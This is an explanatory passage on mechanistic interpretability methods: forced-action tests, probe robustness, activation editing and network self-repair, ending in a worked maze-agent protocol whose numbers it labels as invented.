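An agent that fails after a forced action may lack the computation the tester is looking for, but it may also fail for other reasons. The network may perform the computation on familiar histories but not on unfamiliar ones. It may compute the right answer but choose its action without using it. Or the forced action may have made the task so hard that even an agent with the right computation would do badly.

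Success is ambiguous too. The network may use the computation all the time, or it may normally follow a memorised route and use the computation only when that route stops working.

The table shows what separates each pair of explanations. A benchmark agent is a second agent trained under the conditions of the test.

| Rival explanations | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second |
|---|---|---|
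| Absent, or present but disturbed | The agent fails even when the forced action leads to a familiar situation | The agent succeeds there, and fails more often as its history becomes less familiar |
| Absent, or not connected to action | No probe trained on forced runs finds the quantity | A probe finds the correct value in runs that fail |
| Absent, or the task became harder | A benchmark agent succeeds | A benchmark agent also fails |
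| Disturbed, or not connected to action | The value is wrong in failed runs, and correcting it corrects the action | The value is right in failed runs, and strengthening it changes nothing |
| Disturbed, or the task became harder | At equal difficulty, failures rise with unfamiliarity | At equal familiarity, failures rise with difficulty |
| Not connected to action, or the task became harder | The value is right in failed runs, and a benchmark agent succeeds | A benchmark agent fails even with the right value |
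| In ordinary use, or only a fallback | Editing the value changes behaviour in unforced runs | Editing the value changes behaviour only after a forced action |

The same agent may fail in some runs because it loses track of its position and in others because it tracks its position but doesn't use it.

### What each control rules out

A tester can check whether the override itself causes a failure by comparing runs where an action was forced with runs where the agent chose the same action. If the histories and recorded actions are identical, the activations should normally be identical too, so a difference suggests a fault in the test. When identical histories are too rare, the tester can match runs on whatever affects difficulty, such as the distance to the goal.

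Raising the number of forced actions helps distinguish an absent computation from a disturbed one. If the computation is absent, the agent should fail after the first forced action that requires it, whereas a disturbance can build up over several actions. If each forced action independently caused failure with probability *p*, the success rate after *k* of them would be $(1-p)^k$. With *p* at 5%, that is 95% after one action and 66% after eight. A steeper fall suggests the effects accumulate, although later forced actions may also leave the agent farther from its goal with less time to reach it.

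The tester can also choose forced actions that end in a familiar state. If the agent still fails there, the cause is not an unfamiliar location, though it could be an unfamiliar hidden state. A network without memory carries no hidden state from step to step, so its failure is good evidence that the computation is absent.

A benchmark agent shows how well an agent could do in the test. When Witty and colleagues moved one Amidar enemy along its path, the benchmark agent earned 74% of the baseline reward, so another agent that earned 74% on the same boards would have lost nothing through unfamiliarity. For a forced-action test, the benchmark agent should train with the same kind of forced actions. If it scores high, the task is feasible, but a low score may only mean that its training went badly.

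A network trained with random actions has had varied experience but has not practised the test itself. If it succeeds where the original fails, the original probably failed because its training was narrow. But the new network may have learned a computation that the original never had, so its success does not show that the forced actions merely disrupted a computation in the original. The Sokoban networks trained with a pause action have the same limitation. Coping with forced actions also does not mean that a network's representations are better in general. Witty and colleagues froze the image-processing layers of their agents and retrained the rest on a game with different enemy movements. The agents trained with random opening actions had handled the altered boards best, but they had no consistent advantage in the new game.

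Measures of distribution shift show whether failures happen in situations that were rare in training. They include the likelihood ratio for forced steps, route probability (the average log-probability of the moves so far), and the frequency of similar states in training. Beckmann and colleagues applied the frequency measure to taxi rides without forced moves. States at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of states on routes like those in training and 5.4% of states in the test, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. An illegal move was therefore about 24 times as likely in these states as elsewhere. These states are also difficult, so the measure alone cannot separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

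Restoring a suspected signal tests whether its loss caused the failure. The repaired taxi model completed more detours, and restoring the position signal lowered the probability of an illegal move in all four identified types of detour failure. Random edits of the same size removed at most 9% of that probability, which rules out that any such edit would help.

The testers supplied the correct position in the taxi repair, whereas in *Legible Failures* (2026) the correction comes from the network itself. The paper studies binding errors, in which a language model connects information in its prompt with the wrong entity. A probe decodes an answer from the model's activations, and if the model's output disagrees, an edit pushes the activations towards the decoded answer. The procedure never uses the correct answer, yet it raised accuracy on all eight models. For some of the errors, then, the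 activations must have held a better answer than the one the model gave, as one would expect if a computation were present but poorly connected to action.

### Why a probe can fail after a forced action

A probe trained on ordinary runs learns how activations relate to a quantity in those runs. If the probe fails after a forced action, the network may no longer encode the quantity, may encode it differently, or may have received too little information to compute it.

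Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study has a known sampling error, and the true effects vary between studies by an amount the network has to infer. A probe predicted the studies' total precision from the network's activations. The floor was the score achievable from the sampling errors alone. Here are the R² scores (the share of variation explained) before and after a shift to data dominated by sampling error.

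| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third because the data contained less information. The network captured about the same share of the available information as before.

The network's final estimates also got worse, with errors 12 to 15 times as large on the shifted data as on the original data. Part of this came from the harder data. The network's error was within 3% of an ideal estimator's on the original data and 2.1 to 2.6 times as large as the ideal estimator's on the shifted data, so the ideal estimator's error must have risen roughly five- to sevenfold. The ideal estimator is also given how much the true effects vary, so some of the remaining gap may be unavoidable.

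In a forced-action test, the floor could be the accuracy of the best guess from the latest observation and executed action, and the ceiling the accuracy of the best guess from the whole history. Forced actions may change both, so a tester has to estimate them again after forcing. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the network will appear to recover more of the gap between floor and ceiling than it does.

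A probe can also fail when the activations still contain the information. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal, one type of probe scored 0.63 on short answers from the datasets it was trained on. It scored 0.46 when its training data came from a range of other datasets, and 0.26 to 0.35 under larger shifts. A version that used the network's top layer instead of a middle one scored 0.54 without a shift but fell below zero in two of the shifted tests. Linear probes still worked when the team trained and tested them on each distribution separately, so the relation between the activations and reliability had changed.

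*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes two causes of probe failure in networks that are still training. In probe drift, an old probe falls to near chance, but a new probe can still recover all the information. In representation collapse, newly trained probes fail too. A forced action does not change the weights, but the same comparison of old and new probes applies.

A probe can still work after the input changes. In *Legible Failures*, a fixed probe predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, under each of three changes to the text. With the changes applied two at a time, it still did better in five of the six. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) recommends reporting how well a probe transfers across conditions along with its accuracy.

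For a forced-action test, a researcher can check a probe in four steps:

1. Train a probe on ordinary runs and test it on other ordinary runs.
2. Test the same probe on forced runs.
3. Train a new probe on some of the forced runs and test it on the rest, keeping all steps from one run on the same side of the split.
4. Compare every score with its own floor and ceiling.

If only the new probe works, the network still has the information but encodes it differently. The agent may still be unable to use it, because the network's later layers have fixed weights and, like the old probe, may fail to decode it. If both probes fail, the information may be missing or in a form that neither can read.

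### Forcing actions and editing activations

After a forced action, the network computes its activations from an input the environment produced. When a researcher edits activations directly, the result may be a pattern that no input would produce. The network's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such patterns divergent representations. They give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural points on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They also tested three common editing methods on real networks and found divergence with all of them.

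Divergence can be harmless if it does not affect later layers. It is a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that adds the outputs of three units and classifies an input as A if the sum is positive and as B otherwise. They edited two B inputs by adding to each the average A input minus the average B input.

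| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both B inputs, unedited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit makes the circuit classify both B inputs as A, but this does not confirm that the edit captures how the circuit recognises A. The first edited input gets its positive sum entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input, and a researcher who checked only the classification would miss this. An edit can also have a dormant effect, one that changes behaviour only in a context that wasn't tested.

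Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping edited activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues trained an editing method to bring edited activations close to the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a synthetic task, this cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They warn that smaller divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface on which natural activations lie, rather than in a straight line, which may leave that surface.

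*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags edited activations that lie far from natural ones:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here *a* is the edited activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. The library flags values above 2 by default. But for normally distributed activations with *d* dimensions, D² averages *d*, so even natural activations will usually score above 2 when *d* is large. A threshold based on held-out natural activations would be safer.

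In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested whether a network computes with an edited value. They trained a language model to read a series of moves and write the state after each one. They then edited the activations at one written state, left the text unchanged, and checked the next state the model predicted. The prediction matched the result of applying the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, versus about 2% for comparable random edits. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed accordingly.

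The same control would also work for a maze agent. A tester could edit the agent's encoded position, force one copy to go right and another to go up, and check that the encoded position changes by the corresponding step in each copy.

Shih and colleagues found that edits to activations can also change behaviour without reproducing a natural state. They tested steering vectors, which push activations in a direction associated with a task. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. Vectors of natural size had little effect.

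Forcing actions avoids artificial activations of this kind, but a long series of improbable actions can still activate parts of the network that were inactive in training. Forcing also cannot always separate two quantities that depend on the same history, while an edit might. The two methods are therefore most useful together. For example, researchers can resample a model's reasoning to get natural text, then use an edit to test what information the network uses from it.

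### Success through a fallback

Networks can sometimes compensate for an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer than it had before. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

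McGrath and colleagues describe self-repair with a simple model in which the output *y* depends on an input *u* and a component *x* that normally equals *u*:

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Normally, *x* produces the whole output and *f* contributes nothing. If a researcher sets *x* to zero, *f* supplies *u* and the output stays the same. Someone who measured only the output would wrongly conclude that *x* was unimportant.

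Forcing an action, like removing part of a network, could trigger computation that the network does not use in ordinary runs. Suppose a maze agent follows a memorised sequence of turns and computes its position only when an observation contradicts that sequence. It would recover from a forced move, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it uses its position in ordinary runs too.

To find out whether the agent also uses its encoded position in unforced runs, the tester can edit that position during those runs. If the agent turns where it would have turned from the edited position, it uses position in unforced runs too. If nothing changes, the result is less clear, because another part of the network may have compensated for the edit.

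### A worked protocol for a maze agent

The numbers in this example are invented. A recurrent agent lives in an open nine-by-nine grid room with an unmarked reward in the centre. It starts in the bottom-left corner and normally moves right four times, then up four times. At each step it observes the neighbouring walls and a correct record of the last executed action.

The hypothesis is that the network tracks its position and uses it to choose moves. The main rival hypothesis is that it follows a fixed sequence of moves. The tester will force the agent to make its least likely legal move just before it turns upwards. An agent that tracks its position should still find the reward, while one that follows a fixed sequence should miss it by a square.

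A run succeeds if the agent reaches the reward within 20 moves of the last forced one, which is ample because no square is more than eight moves from the reward. After the forced moves, the agent always takes its top-scoring action, so every run is repeatable. The tester first confirms that an unforced copy reproduces the original run. In 200 cases where the agent chose the unlikely move itself, forcing that move at the same point in a copy gives identical activations, which shows that the override itself does not alter them.

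**Behaviour.** The tester runs each condition 1,000 times.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| No forced moves | 99% |
| One forced move | 96% |
| Two forced moves | 92% |
| Four forced moves | 75% |
| Eight forced moves | 41% |
| Eight forced moves that return to the same square | 70% |
| Benchmark agent, eight forced moves | 97% |

The agent succeeds 96% of the time after one forced move, so it can't be following a fixed sequence of moves. The benchmark agent's results show that the task is still feasible after eight forced moves. If each forced move independently caused failure 3% of the time, the success rate after eight would be about 78%, so the effects seem to accumulate. An unfamiliar location explains only part of the drop, because 30% of runs fail even when the agent ends up back on its usual square.

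**Probes.** A position probe trained on ordinary runs is correct 98% of the time on new ordinary runs, but 45% of the time after eight forced moves. A new probe, trained on a separate set of forced runs, reaches 62%. The best guess from the latest input is correct 40% of the time in ordinary runs and 15% after forcing. The starting square and the record of actions determine the position exactly, so the ceiling is 100% in both cases. The share of the gap recovered is

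$$\frac{0.98-0.40}{1-0.40} \approx 0.97 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.62-0.15}{1-0.15} \approx 0.55$$

The network has lost some of the information, but less than the old probe indicated. The tester then compares the new probe's output with the result of each run.

| Probe's answer after eight forced moves | Reached the reward | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position | 385 | 235 |
| Wrong position | 25 | 355 |

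The tester repeats these 1,000 runs but sets the position signal to its average value for the true square, as measured in ordinary runs. Of the runs that had failed, 310 of the 355 with a wrong position now succeed, as do 70 of the 235 with a correct one. Ten runs that had succeeded now fail. The success rate rises from 41% to 78%, while random edits of the same size leave it at 41%.

In 1,000 unforced runs, the tester edits the position signal to indicate column 4 while the agent is in column 3. The agent turns upwards one column early in 880 runs, compared with 30 after random edits. It therefore uses the position signal in its ordinary behaviour, not only as a fallback after a forced action.

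The network tracks its position and uses it in ordinary runs, but a series of unlikely moves disrupts this tracking. That explains at least 310 of the 590 failures after eight forced moves. Restoring the signal rescued another 70 runs in which the probe had already found the correct position, perhaps because the network had encoded it in a form its later layers could not use. Another 165 runs still failed after the tester restored the signal, even though the probe could read the correct position. The position may not have influenced the choice of action, or the network may have lost something else, such as the location of the reward. In the remaining 45 failures, the position was wrong and restoring the signal did not correct it. The tests do not show why.
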